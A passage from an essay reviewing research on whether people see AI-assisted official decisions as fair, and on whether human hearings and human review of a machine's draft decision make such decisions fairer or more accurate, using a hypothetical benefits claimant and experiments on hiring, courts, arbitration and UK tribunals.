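Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a participant would choose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
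| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human looks again at rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

So these job seekers valued a human decision-maker about as much as a system that made a third as many mistakes. They valued an audit far less, since it might improve the system but gives an individual applicant nothing to use in their own case.

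Wang and colleagues also tested why people want an appeal, which in their study meant that a human would look again at a rejection. They found that an appeal was worth about as much to applicants when the system had a 30 percent error rate as when it had a 10 percent error rate. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, an appeal should have been worth much more under the worse system, which wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 5 percentage points would count as negligible, and the evidence put the difference within 3. This is stronger evidence of similarity than Chen and colleagues had when they compared the two kinds of hearing, because they only failed to find a significant difference.

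People did not value human involvement more when a system made more errors. Having a human involved raised the chance that they would choose a system by 28.5 percentage points when 10 percent of qualified applicants were rejected, 28.9 points at 20 percent and 23.9 points at 30 percent.

This is evidence against the view that people value an appeal only because it makes decisions more accurate. It fits the relational view, on which an appeal shows respect however often the system errs. But there are other explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that people may trust appeals less when a system makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Participants may also have counted the good features in the table without working out how an appeal and an error rate would combine, which would produce the same result.

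Self-interest would also explain the result. An applicant who wants the job has a reason to want a second chance even if the rejection was correct, and that reason need not grow stronger as the error rate rises. This is close to Thibaut and Walker's theory, in which people want influence because they want to win. The experiment is therefore evidence that accuracy is not the only reason people value an appeal, but it does not show that respect is the other reason.

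The numbers also may not apply directly to Joan. The appeal in this study promised review by a human, but no chance to tell the reviewer anything. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeal was free and took no time. In a study of loan refusals that Wang and colleagues cite, people cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Hiring also differs from a dispute, because an employer who turns down a good applicant usually owes that person nothing, and the applicant can try elsewhere. Joan was entitled to her benefit, and only one office pays it.

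### Replies that make people feel heard

In all these experiments, participants only read descriptions of machines on a screen. Psychologists have also studied people who received actual replies from language models, usually about a personal problem. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of being told who wrote it. Participants received a message written by either a human or an AI, and the researchers labelled it as coming from a human or an AI regardless of its real source.

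The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human ones did. But people felt less heard when they believed that a message came from an AI. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the two effects were of similar size and roughly cancelled out. The label did less harm among people with a positive attitude to AI, so the penalty may shrink as such attitudes spread. (It could also grow, if people come to associate AI with refused claims.)

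People may prefer a human even when they like the machine's words better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would write them a sympathetic reply, and always told them truthfully who had written it. Participants chose the human between 57 and 62 percent of the time in four studies, but in the three that measured feeling heard, the AI's replies made them feel more heard.

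In three of the four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. In the last study, 148 people described six events from their own lives, both good and bad, and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. Participants then received up to two replies, one from a stranger and one from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. People chose the human for 58 percent of the events, though about a quarter of people chose the AI for most of their events. On the seven-point scale for feeling heard, the AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher than the strangers'.

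The AI's advantage depended on how good the human replies were. In one study, research assistants wrote the human replies and the AI led by 0.84 points. In another, the human replies were either written by trained crisis responders or chosen by raters as especially good, and the lead fell to 0.21. People also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, so the humans had the harder job if people took their most painful experiences to them.

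Outside observers can be even more favourable to machines. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies by crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each. In the courtroom stories, by contrast, outside observers marked machines down. This suggests that people don't generally object to words from a machine, and that their reluctance has more to do with its power to decide.

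None of the people or programs that replied in these studies had any such power. Wenger and colleagues measured feeling heard by asking whether a reply made people feel comforted, cared for and validated. A kind letter could make Joan feel all three without restarting her payment. The AI in the experiment by Yin and colleagues did well partly because it offered emotional support and held back on practical suggestions. That is a good way for a friend to respond but a poor one for a benefits office, where the most respectful thing anyone could do is ask Joan when she worked the overtime.

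People who take part in a decision seem to expect more than comfort. In interviews reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants in an experiment on group decisions connected feeling heard with being able to see what became of their contributions. One connected it directly with getting the result they wanted.

A machine might still have an advantage with claimants who are ashamed of their situation. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people who needed support after a minor slight or a rude remark. In some of the studies, participants had real conversations with a human or an AI. They were less afraid that the AI would think badly of them than that a human would, and felt better as a result. Raveendhran and Foulk suggest that people do not expect a machine to care enough to judge them. Someone who would find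 it humiliating to discuss debts with an official might therefore speak more freely to a program. But it is hard to know whether this would hold if the program also decided the claim, since it would then be judging them.

### Interviews with a job at stake

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes the jobs as entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI interviewed others in spoken conversation, and a third group could choose between the two. Human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

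Job applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Both groups gave similar ratings to the interview and the recruiter, and they were similarly likely to accept an offer. So the large penalty from the robot-court stories did not appear when people talked to a machine about their own prospects.

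eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was more convenient. But applicants rated the AI as significantly less natural than human interviewers, and technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of its interviews.

This is the best evidence that people can accept talking to a machine, but we can learn little from it about whether they would accept a machine's decision. The AI asked the questions and humans made the decisions, so every applicant could still expect a human to consider what they had said. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, also cautions that the trial covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job, and that some applicants refused to talk to the AI. An interview is also friendlier than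 a dispute, because the applicant is trying to make a good impression and has not yet had anything taken away.

Many people give up when there is no conversation. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked some applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, and 85 percent did. They invited others to an online interview with a human, and 68 percent took part. They asked most applicants to record answers to questions on a website, with nobody at the other end, and only 40 percent finished.

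The human interviewer read out the same questions the website used, with instructions not to depart from them, so better questions are unlikely to explain the difference between 68 and 40 percent. The presence of another person may have contributed, but other explanations are possible. In a separate experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair, and also that employers invited more candidates to them, which would make the job harder to get. The 68 percent is also a rough figure, because only 94 people were invited to a live interview.

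Avery and colleagues also told the people making recordings whether a human or an AI would assess them. Those who expected an AI were 3 percentage points less likely to finish, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the courtroom stories, who decided mattered a good deal. The applicants might also have said in a survey that they disliked AI assessment, but recorded their answers anyway because they needed work. Wang and colleagues found some sign of this, since 7.8 percent of their job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers who used it. Low dropout is therefore weak evidence that people find a procedure fair, especially when, like Joan, they have little choice but to take part.

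A machine's ability to converse does not guarantee that people will take part. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions based on the candidate's answers. Of 4,323 applicants invited, 1,108 completed the interview, or about a quarter. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes and there was no comparison group with a human interviewer, so it is impossible to tell how many people were put off by the machine and how many by the length. Still, if an agency offered hearings of this kind and three-quarters of claimants never finished, it would be hard to call the hearings an adequate substitute for human ones.

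An experiment in *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) comes closer to what would happen if an agency let a machine both hear Joan and decide her claim. Participants were told that an AI would interview them and then give them the hiring decision. They answered its questions aloud, it rejected all of them, and they rated how fair the procedure had been. They were judging their own treatment, which avoids a major weakness of the courtroom stories. But the job was not real, and the researchers had fixed the rejections in advance. The experiment compared the effects of giving the AI different faces, so nobody had a human interviewer. To measure the fairness gap in such a setting, researchers would also need a human to interview and reject some of the participants.

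## Is it enough that a human signs the machine's decision?

Agencies rarely leave a decision entirely to a machine. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) notes that most current systems are based on the premise that a human should keep some part in the decision. In Joan's case, the program might draft the letter that stops her payment and an official might approve it. She could then no longer complain that a machine had decided alone, but the official might know no more about her overtime than the program did.

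### A brief look restores the ratings

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how much the human has to do before people are satisfied. Three of its five authors also worked on the robot-court experiments. The 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority. People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. This fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even if the human hardly scrutinised it.

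A seminar abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study, with more than 4,800 observations. Some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. In both groups, the judge either used an algorithm or worked alone. A brief review was enough to close the gap completely.

This worries the researchers, because a court could win back public approval without improving its decisions. Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for some defendants because of errors in their criminal records. People object to being judged by a machine, so the court has a judge glance at each recommendation before it takes effect. The judge misses the errors and the same defendants go to jail, but the public now rates the procedure as highly as an ordinary court's. Chen and colleagues use the term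 human-washing for a nominal human check that makes a machine's decision look legitimate without improving it. The check may even make things worse, because it quiets complaints that might have led someone to find the errors.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to describe a way of talking. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests that a system is safe without saying what the human is supposed to do or what they achieve. If people react to the mere presence of a human, an agency has little reason to explain what that human does.

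The human reviewer did not reassure everyone equally. In the published experiments, the review removed the whole fairness gap between the human and robot courts among White and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals. The earlier version also found that Black participants saw a smaller difference between the courts in the first place. Perhaps a human judge most reassures people who expect human judges to treat them well. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a 2021 experiment with a similar result, in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when they saw a picture suggesting that the local police employed few Black officers. But Black participants in the courtroom study still rated the robot court as less fair than the human one, so the results don't show that they wanted machines to judge them.

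### Four ways to share the work

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, produced more detailed and slightly more hopeful results. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of three kinds of official decision: where the police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where the authorities should settle refugees. Each participant read about one division of labour between human and algorithm, the same in all three settings, and did not learn how any case turned out.

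| Division of labour | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| An algorithm advises, and a human always analyses the case too | 5.20 |
| A human decides alone | 4.89 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 |

An algorithm deciding alone scored 0.25 points lower than a human deciding alone. Having a human sometimes look into the case recovered 0.20 of those points, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. This experiment, too, suggests that a little human involvement recovers most of what is lost when an algorithm decides alone.

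However, people did notice how much work the human did. A procedure in which the human always analysed the case scored 0.36 points higher than one in which the human usually didn't, and also scored higher than the human working alone. But in the 2026 experiments the intensity of the review made no such difference, perhaps partly because of the wording. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", which is a much plainer warning than saying that a judge's review was brief. If the wording did matter, telling people exactly what the reviewer does would offer some protection against human-washing.

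The researchers also asked participants how accurate they thought each procedure was. Adjusting for these answers cut the advantage of the thorough human with an algorithm over the human alone from 0.25 points to 0.11, but cut the penalty for the algorithm alone only from 0.25 to 0.21. People seem to like a thorough review largely because they expect it to get more cases right, and to dislike an unsupervised machine mostly for other reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion drawn from the robot-court experiments, that people object to machines mainly on grounds such as accuracy. Both analyses are weakened, however, because people rated accuracy only after they had rated fairness.

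### Overseers who make no difference

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by contrast, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from adding a human. They showed 267 people a fictional process for approving loans, varying whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether the applicant could contest the decision. Explanations made people feel that the applicant had been fairly informed, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence that the human overseer helped with either. Further analysis suggested that an overseer might even make the process seem less consistent and more biased, understandably, since two officials may treat the same applicant differently.

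This contrast is important for someone in Joan's position, because a right to contest lets her use what she knows, whereas an overseer works out of her sight. Still, people could rate the applicant's voice and influence poorly even when there was an appeal, and Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs tested made people feel more fairly treated. They also mention a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, but point out that it compared different kinds of appeal and so cannot show whether having an appeal is better than having none.

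The loan study may have been too small to detect the benefit of an overseer. If about half of the 267 participants read about an overseer, and ratings varied as much as in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the study had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about half a point or more. A mostly passive human added 0.20 points in that experiment, and the loan study would probably not have detected an effect that small.

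Yurrita and other colleagues later proposed another explanation, based on how the human and the machine share the work. In the loan study, the algorithm made the decisions and a human stepped in when it was unsure. In another study that found no benefit, a human supervised every decision the algorithm made. Engineers call both arrangements supervisory control, as opposed to advisory control, in which the machine only advises and the human decides.

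In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested the advisory arrangement with 223 people, using a system that Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI assessed a reported property and a warning letter went out based on that assessment. In the other, the AI flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the warning. People rated the second version about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

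That is several times the difference in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, but the order of the questions may have inflated it. Participants answered seventeen questions about the decider's ability, goodwill and integrity before they rated fairness, which may have led them to give more weight to who was deciding.

The distinction between advising and supervising fits most of the results. The judge in the 2026 experiments kept the final authority, and so did the official who usually relied on the algorithm. People may care more about who makes the final decision than about how much effort goes into it. But the distinction can depend only on how the role is described. An official who approves 99 of every 100 drafts could be called a decision-maker who takes advice or an overseer who rarely steps in. An agency could switch between these descriptions without changing the official's work.

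An official can also have the last word without listening to anyone. Before the experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers. One wanted to talk to somebody who could understand "what I'm afraid of". Another thought that officials should give owners a chance to "defend and argue", and that someone should check the AI's results because databases can be out of date, a problem close to Joan's. In the experiment, however, the civil servant assessed the system's output, and the owner had no part in the process until the warning. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the goodwill of the AI alone at −1.68 and that of the AI with the civil servant at −0.49. Adding the civil servant made the decision-maker seem less cold, but participants still doubted that it cared about the owner.

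### What reviewers do with the machine's advice

A human check would have value beyond its effect on ratings if reviewers reliably caught the machine's mistakes, but the evidence is discouraging. In an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that overseers were as likely to follow the advice of a discriminatory AI as that of a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

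Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between equally qualified job applicants for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI models that favoured applicants of certain races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people with no advice or neutral advice chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, people followed its advice, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice.

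The human reviewers in this experiment would have chosen evenly on their own, so they were not simply adding their own prejudices to the machine's. When put in charge of a biased machine, they signed off on its biased decisions.

Joan's reviewer might do better, because her problem is easy to spot once she has explained it. A reviewer who reads that she did the work last autumn has a specific reason to doubt the draft. The people choosing between résumés had no applicant to tell them that something was wrong, and racial bias is hard to spot in a single case because any one choice between two qualified people looks reasonable. A hearing may therefore make reviewers less deferential as well as better informed, but these experiments did not test that.

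Reviewers can also reject advice they should have taken. American judges in one study used a risk-assessment tool that recommended alternatives to prison, such as probation, for offenders it rated unlikely to reoffend. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), about 14 percent of offenders reoffended when the judge followed such a recommendation, compared with 25.71 percent when the judge overrode it and sent them to prison or jail.

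The figures do not prove that the judges were wrong to override the tool, though they look like a strong case for following its advice. The judges may have jailed people they had good reason to consider riskier, for instance because of something they learned in court. Such people would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. Jail itself may also have made reoffending more likely, because people lost their jobs and homes, in which case the overrides did harm. The study also found that racial bias persisted, which could happen if judges accepted lenient advice more readily for some defendants than for others.

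A hearing is pointless if the reviewer can't change the result, but a reviewer who can will sometimes use that power badly. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, observes that these tools have made the limitations of human judgment clearer. An agency that wants a human to catch the machine's errors has to accept that the human will introduce some new ones, and should find out whether those are more common than the machine's.

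### Inside an AI arbitration

It can be difficult to say who has heard a party when the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is used. Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a building's owner for extra work, which the contract requires the owner to approve in writing. The roofer has an email from the owner that reads "go ahead as discussed", and three earlier invoices for extra work that the owner paid without written approval.

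Both sides must agree to use the service, so a roofer who wants to speak to a human can refuse, while Joan cannot. Agreeing may make the lack of a hearing easier to accept, but it is not a hearing. Submitting documents gives the roofer a voice, but no one testifies, so the case must be one that documents can settle.

Next, the program summarises each side's case and the parties check the summary. If the summary describes the email as a general remark about the project, the roofer can point out that it was about the extra work. This is the closest the roofer comes to a conversation, and the roofer's only hearing so far has been from a machine.

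The program then drafts the award without showing it to the parties. The draft might reject the claim because "go ahead as discussed" does not specify what the owner approved. The roofer would have a good reply, because the owner had paid for extra work three times before without insisting on written approval. But the roofer may not have thought to stress those invoices, and would not learn that they matter until the award is final. The summary check protects the roofer against misreadings of the case, but not against bad reasoning from a correct reading.

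The human arbitrator's review of the draft is the roofer's only chance to be heard by a human. An arbitrator who reads the original submissions may notice the three invoices and ask whether the owner had given up the right to insist on written approval, but one who reads only a tidy summary and a well-written draft has little reason to look for the invoices.

The signature has a legal use whether or not anyone has heard the roofer. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that current American federal law does not allow courts to enforce an award made with no human involvement. If the findings of Chen and colleagues carry over to real parties, the signature will also make the award seem fairer, even if the arbitrator never opened the roofer's documents.

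### When a review is also a hearing

A review counts as a human hearing if the reviewer has the person's own words, enough time to consider them, the power to change the result, and a duty to answer.

The reviewer needs the person's own words because a summary can be accurate and still leave out what matters. Suppose Joan writes, "Yes, I got $1,400 in March, but it was for overtime I did last autumn." A program that looks for undeclared income might report that the claimant confirms receiving $1,400 in March. That is true, but it omits when she earned the money, and an official who read it would feel more confident about stopping her payment.

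The time available for each review is easy to measure. An official who must approve 240 drafts in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is enough to check the name on a letter but not to call a former employer. The 2026 experiments suggest that the public hardly distinguishes a brief review from a thorough one, so public opinion is unlikely to force an agency to allow more time, and someone has to set the number of cases per official deliberately.

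The power to change the result must exist in practice as well as on paper. Yurrita and colleagues, in their holiday-rental study, define human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change the algorithm's output. An official may have the authority to disagree with the program but need a supervisor's permission and a written justification to do so, while agreeing takes one click. A good way to test whether officials' power is real is to slip some drafts with known mistakes into their work, much as the résumé experiment did, and see how many they catch. Counting how often they disagree won't show this, because a low number could mean that the program is good or that nobody is checking.

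The duty to answer requires the reviewer to tell the person why their explanation did or did not change the result. If the scheme counted wages in the month when the employer paid them, Joan would still lose her April payment. But the reviewer could reply that the office accepts she did the work in autumn, and that only the date of payment counts under the rule. Unlike a reply that her comments "have been considered", this would show her that somebody had understood her and tell her which rule to challenge.

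A language model can easily write the better reply too, with a thoughtful sentence about each of Joan's points, and an official can sign it unread. So the duty to answer works only together with the other conditions. It would help if officials recorded their own view of the person's explanation before seeing the program's draft. Yurrita and colleagues mention measures of this kind, known as cognitive forcing functions, as a possible remedy for relying too heavily on AI.

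The same problem arises in the roofer's case, where the roofer can get an answer only through an award that a program drafted, so the arbitrator has to make sure the award answers the roofer's arguments. In a case like Joan's, a benefits office could meet all four conditions with little effort. If an official reads her sentence about the overtime, confirms the dates with her old employer, restarts the payment and writes to tell her why, she has had a human hearing, even if a program typed the letter.

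## Do hearings make decisions more accurate?

Besides bringing out the date of Joan's overtime, a hearing could make the decision more accurate by letting the official ask about anything odd in the file. The official may find that Joan has misunderstood the letter or that the office has misunderstood her. But the official also hears her voice and sees her clothes and manner, which can mislead as well as inform. Nobody has a list of right answers to check decisions against, so most of the evidence is about how often claimants win.

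### Claimants who speak win more often

People in the United Kingdom who lose a benefit can appeal to a tribunal, and can usually choose between a spoken hearing and a decision based on documents alone. In 1997, claimants won 43.6 percent of appeals with a spoken hearing and 12.9 percent of those decided on documents alone, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. Law Centre NI (2026), a legal charity in Northern Ireland, obtained more recent figures for appeals there over Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra costs, and Universal Credit, which supports people on low incomes.

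| Appeals | Won after a spoken hearing | Won on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1997, all benefits | 43.6% | 12.9% |
| Northern Ireland, 2025–26, all benefits | 58.2% | 25.2% |
| Northern Ireland, 2025–26, PIP only | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| Northern Ireland, 2025–26, Universal Credit only | 44.5% | 14.1% |

Part of the 33-point gap in Northern Ireland comes from the mix of benefits rather than from speaking. PIP claimants win more often than Universal Credit claimants, with or without a hearing, and they account for 57 percent of decisions made after a hearing but 43 percent of those made on paper. The gap is smaller within each benefit, at 24 points for PIP and 30 for Universal Credit.

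Even within one benefit, people with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, half with strong cases and half with weak ones, and a hearing raises everyone's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that most people with strong cases choose to attend and most with weak cases do not.

| Type of case | Choose a hearing | Win at the hearing | Choose paper | Win on paper |
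|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 strong | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 500 weak | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

In this example, hearings add only 10 points but seem to add 34, about the same as the real gap in Northern Ireland. The other 24 points come from who chose to attend.

Something like this probably happens in real tribunals. According to the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service (2026), claimants in Scotland choose the type of hearing unless the case defaults to paper, and the defaults may include people who have given up. Advisers may also matter. Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* reports a 72.3 percent success rate for PIP claimants who had a representative with them. A good adviser may improve a case, but may also take on the better cases and encourage those clients to attend.

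Selection can also make hearings look less useful than they are. In the United States, state officials first decide disability claims from documents, and claimants they refuse can eventually ask for a hearing before a judge. The judges allowed more than half of the appealed claims, according to *More Effort Needed to Assess Consistency of Disability Decisions* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But agency staff can grant an appeal without a hearing if the documents are convincing enough, which removes some of the strongest cases before a judge hears them. Claimants can also add evidence between the two decisions, so the judge may not be looking at the same case that the state officials refused.

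### One appeal, sixty-six tribunals

In *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, Thomas and Genn (2013) avoided the selection problem by having 66 real tribunal panels decide the same appeal. A mother had claimed Disability Living Allowance, which PIP has since begun to replace, for her ten-year-old son with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the government had refused. Some panels read only the original papers. Others also watched a film reconstruction of the hearing. The rest received a written account of the new facts from the hearing instead of the film.

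| What the panel received | Panels that allowed the appeal |
|---|---|
| Original papers | 24% |
| Original papers and the film | 60% |
| Original papers and the new facts in writing | 50% |

The new facts alone raised the success rate by 26 points, and seeing and hearing the mother added 10 more. Those 10 points could easily be due to chance, because only 30 panels were divided between the two paper versions. So most of this hearing's benefit seems to have come from the new facts.

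*Tribunal Decision-Making*, an earlier discussion paper by Genn and Thomas on the same experiment, lists the missing facts, which included the boy's medication, what he did at night, and his violence towards his mother and siblings. These facts mattered because one legal test was whether he needed constant supervision to avoid endangering himself or others. The original papers contained a school report that he had no problems at school. Among panel members who rejected the appeal, 80 percent called this report important to their decision, compared with 41 percent of those who allowed the appeal.

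Like Joan, the mother could not know which omission would make her claim fail. A better form would have helped her, and Genn and Thomas recommend collecting better information at the start of a claim. But somebody has to discover what the form leaves out, and in this case that happened at the hearing.

The experiment may understate what a hearing can do, because panels watching a film could not ask their own questions. Panels with the written facts also chose to adjourn almost twice as often as those who saw the film, mostly to get medical evidence. An adjournment can mean months of waiting, so a paper decision is not always quicker.

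None of this proves that the panels that allowed the appeal were right. Thomas and Genn deliberately chose a finely balanced case, on which the original panel had also disagreed. Still, a panel that knows about the boy's violence can better judge whether he endangers others than one that has only the school report.

### New facts or a second opinion?

A claimant can also win because the tribunal disagrees with the department about facts that both already had. Genn and Thomas mention a pilot project in which panels attributed 71 percent of their reversals of Disability Living Allowance decisions to evidence from the spoken hearing. *Personal Independence Payment* (2024), the Department for Work and Pensions' answer to a question in Parliament, gives the recorded reasons why PIP decisions were overturned.

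| Recorded reason | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing spoken evidence | 75% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
| Convincing new documents | 6% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

By 2023, then, most successful claimants had apparently benefited more from a second opinion than from saying anything new. A careful rereading of the file might have helped many of them as much as a hearing did. The records are crude, though, because the department counts only one reason per appeal. A panel might also report "substantially the same facts" when the claimant had said nothing new but had persuaded it to believe what was already on the form.

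### Seeing and believing

Panel members who had seen the boy's mother on film were the most likely to believe her, more so than those who had the same facts in writing. Genn and Thomas point out that she presented her evidence reasonably well, and ask whether a less capable speaker would have been as believable. In the New York welfare case, the U.S. Supreme Court thought written submissions were a poor basis for judging whether someone is telling the truth. If that is right, the panel members who saw her might have judged her more accurately.

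Research on lying suggests that a person's manner is a poor guide to their honesty. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 research papers in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. Participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A decision-maker who trusts Joan because she looks honest, or doubts her because she avoids eye contact, has learned very little. Questions about facts are more promising because an official can check the answers, for example by asking Joan's old employer when she did the overtime.

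A live hearing also shows the decision-maker a person's race, accent and appearance, any of which could prejudice the result. Deciding from documents does not remove this danger, as the résumé experiment with biased AI advice showed. Nor does it stop judges from responding to a person's character when the law makes it irrelevant. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which 31 US federal judges considered an appeal against a war crimes conviction, using only documents. Some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who showed no remorse and mocked the court. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction, all the judges who read about the remorseless defendant upheld it, but only 40 percent of those who read about the remorseful one did. The groups were small, and a judge might have thought that remorse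 was evidence of the defendant's state of mind during the war.

The outcome also depends heavily on which judge hears the claim. GAO's *Social Security Disability* analysed about 3.3 million decisions made on US disability appeals between 2007 and 2015. It estimated that a typical claim had a 42 percent chance of success before a judge who allowed few claims and an 88 percent chance before one who allowed many. Easier cases are unlikely to explain much of this gap, because hearing offices generally assign cases in rotation and the estimate adjusts for differences between claimants and between offices.

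If one judge of each kind decided the same 100 typical claims, they would disagree about at least 46 of them. If every claim has a right answer, one of the two judges would be wrong in each of those cases. This 46-point difference is larger than the 36-point difference between the panels that read the boy's original papers and those that also saw the film. A claimant might therefore gain more from a different judge than from a hearing.

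### Hearings by telephone and video

Before March 2020, US disability claimants could attend hearings by telephone only in limited circumstances (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2022). The pandemic changed this, and in August 2024 the Social Security Administration, which runs the hearings, adopted a rule that made telephone and online video standard options. One public commenter on the proposed rule called the number of claimants who wanted to attend in person "vanishingly small", while others argued that a judge needs to be in the room to observe someone's condition fully.

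Success rates for each type of hearing could help to settle this, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, urged the agency to publish them. In Northern Ireland, Law Centre NI reports that claimants won 54.1 percent of appeals heard in person and 49.3 percent of those heard remotely. The gap was wider in appeals over Personal Independence Payment (PIP), where claimants won 65.1 percent in person and 56.6 percent remotely.

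However, these figures seem to include paper decisions. The in-person and remote appeals add up to the same totals as the spoken and paper appeals, both for wins and for losses. Tribunals refused 359 appeals on paper but recorded only 260 refusals as remote, so at least 99 of the paper refusals must have been counted as in-person. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how claimants fare when they talk to a tribunal by telephone. Claimants may also choose the telephone because they are too ill to travel, which could raise or lower their chances of winning.

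Two older American studies avoid some of this difficulty because the people in them did not choose video. Shari Diamond and colleagues (2010) found in *Efficiency and Cost* that when courts in Cook County, Illinois, began to hold most bail hearings by closed-circuit television, the average bail in those cases rose by about half. It did not change significantly for the serious charges that judges still heard in person. Ingrid Eagly (2015) found in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* that detained immigrants were more likely to be deported if their hearings took place by video. People on video were less likely to find a lawyer or to apply to stay in the country at all, but judges did not reject their claims more often.

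Eagly's result suggests that claimants' win rates alone are not enough to judge hearings. If a procedure discourages people from making their case, the success rate among those who persist can stay the same while more people lose overall. But the immigrants Eagly studied were all in detention. A claimant at home who cannot afford the journey or has no one to look after a child may only be able to attend a hearing by telephone.

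### Can a machine ask the right questions?

A hearing involves drawing out the facts and judging what they mean under the rules. Different people, or machines, could do these two jobs. The experiment with the boy's appeal suggests that little is lost by separating them, since panels that received the new facts in writing decided much as those that saw the film did. If a program could draw out the same facts, an official might be able to decide from its notes.

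Joan's case would need only one question, but the mother's is harder because the program would have to recognise that a file about a disabled child has no information about the nights. The best evidence that language models can do this comes from medicine. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult both a language model and a family doctor by typed chat. Specialists found the model's diagnoses more accurate than the doctors'. When the researchers gave the model transcripts of the doctors' conversations instead of its own, it diagnosed about equally well. This suggests the model was roughly as good as the doctors at drawing out the facts, and better at interpreting them.

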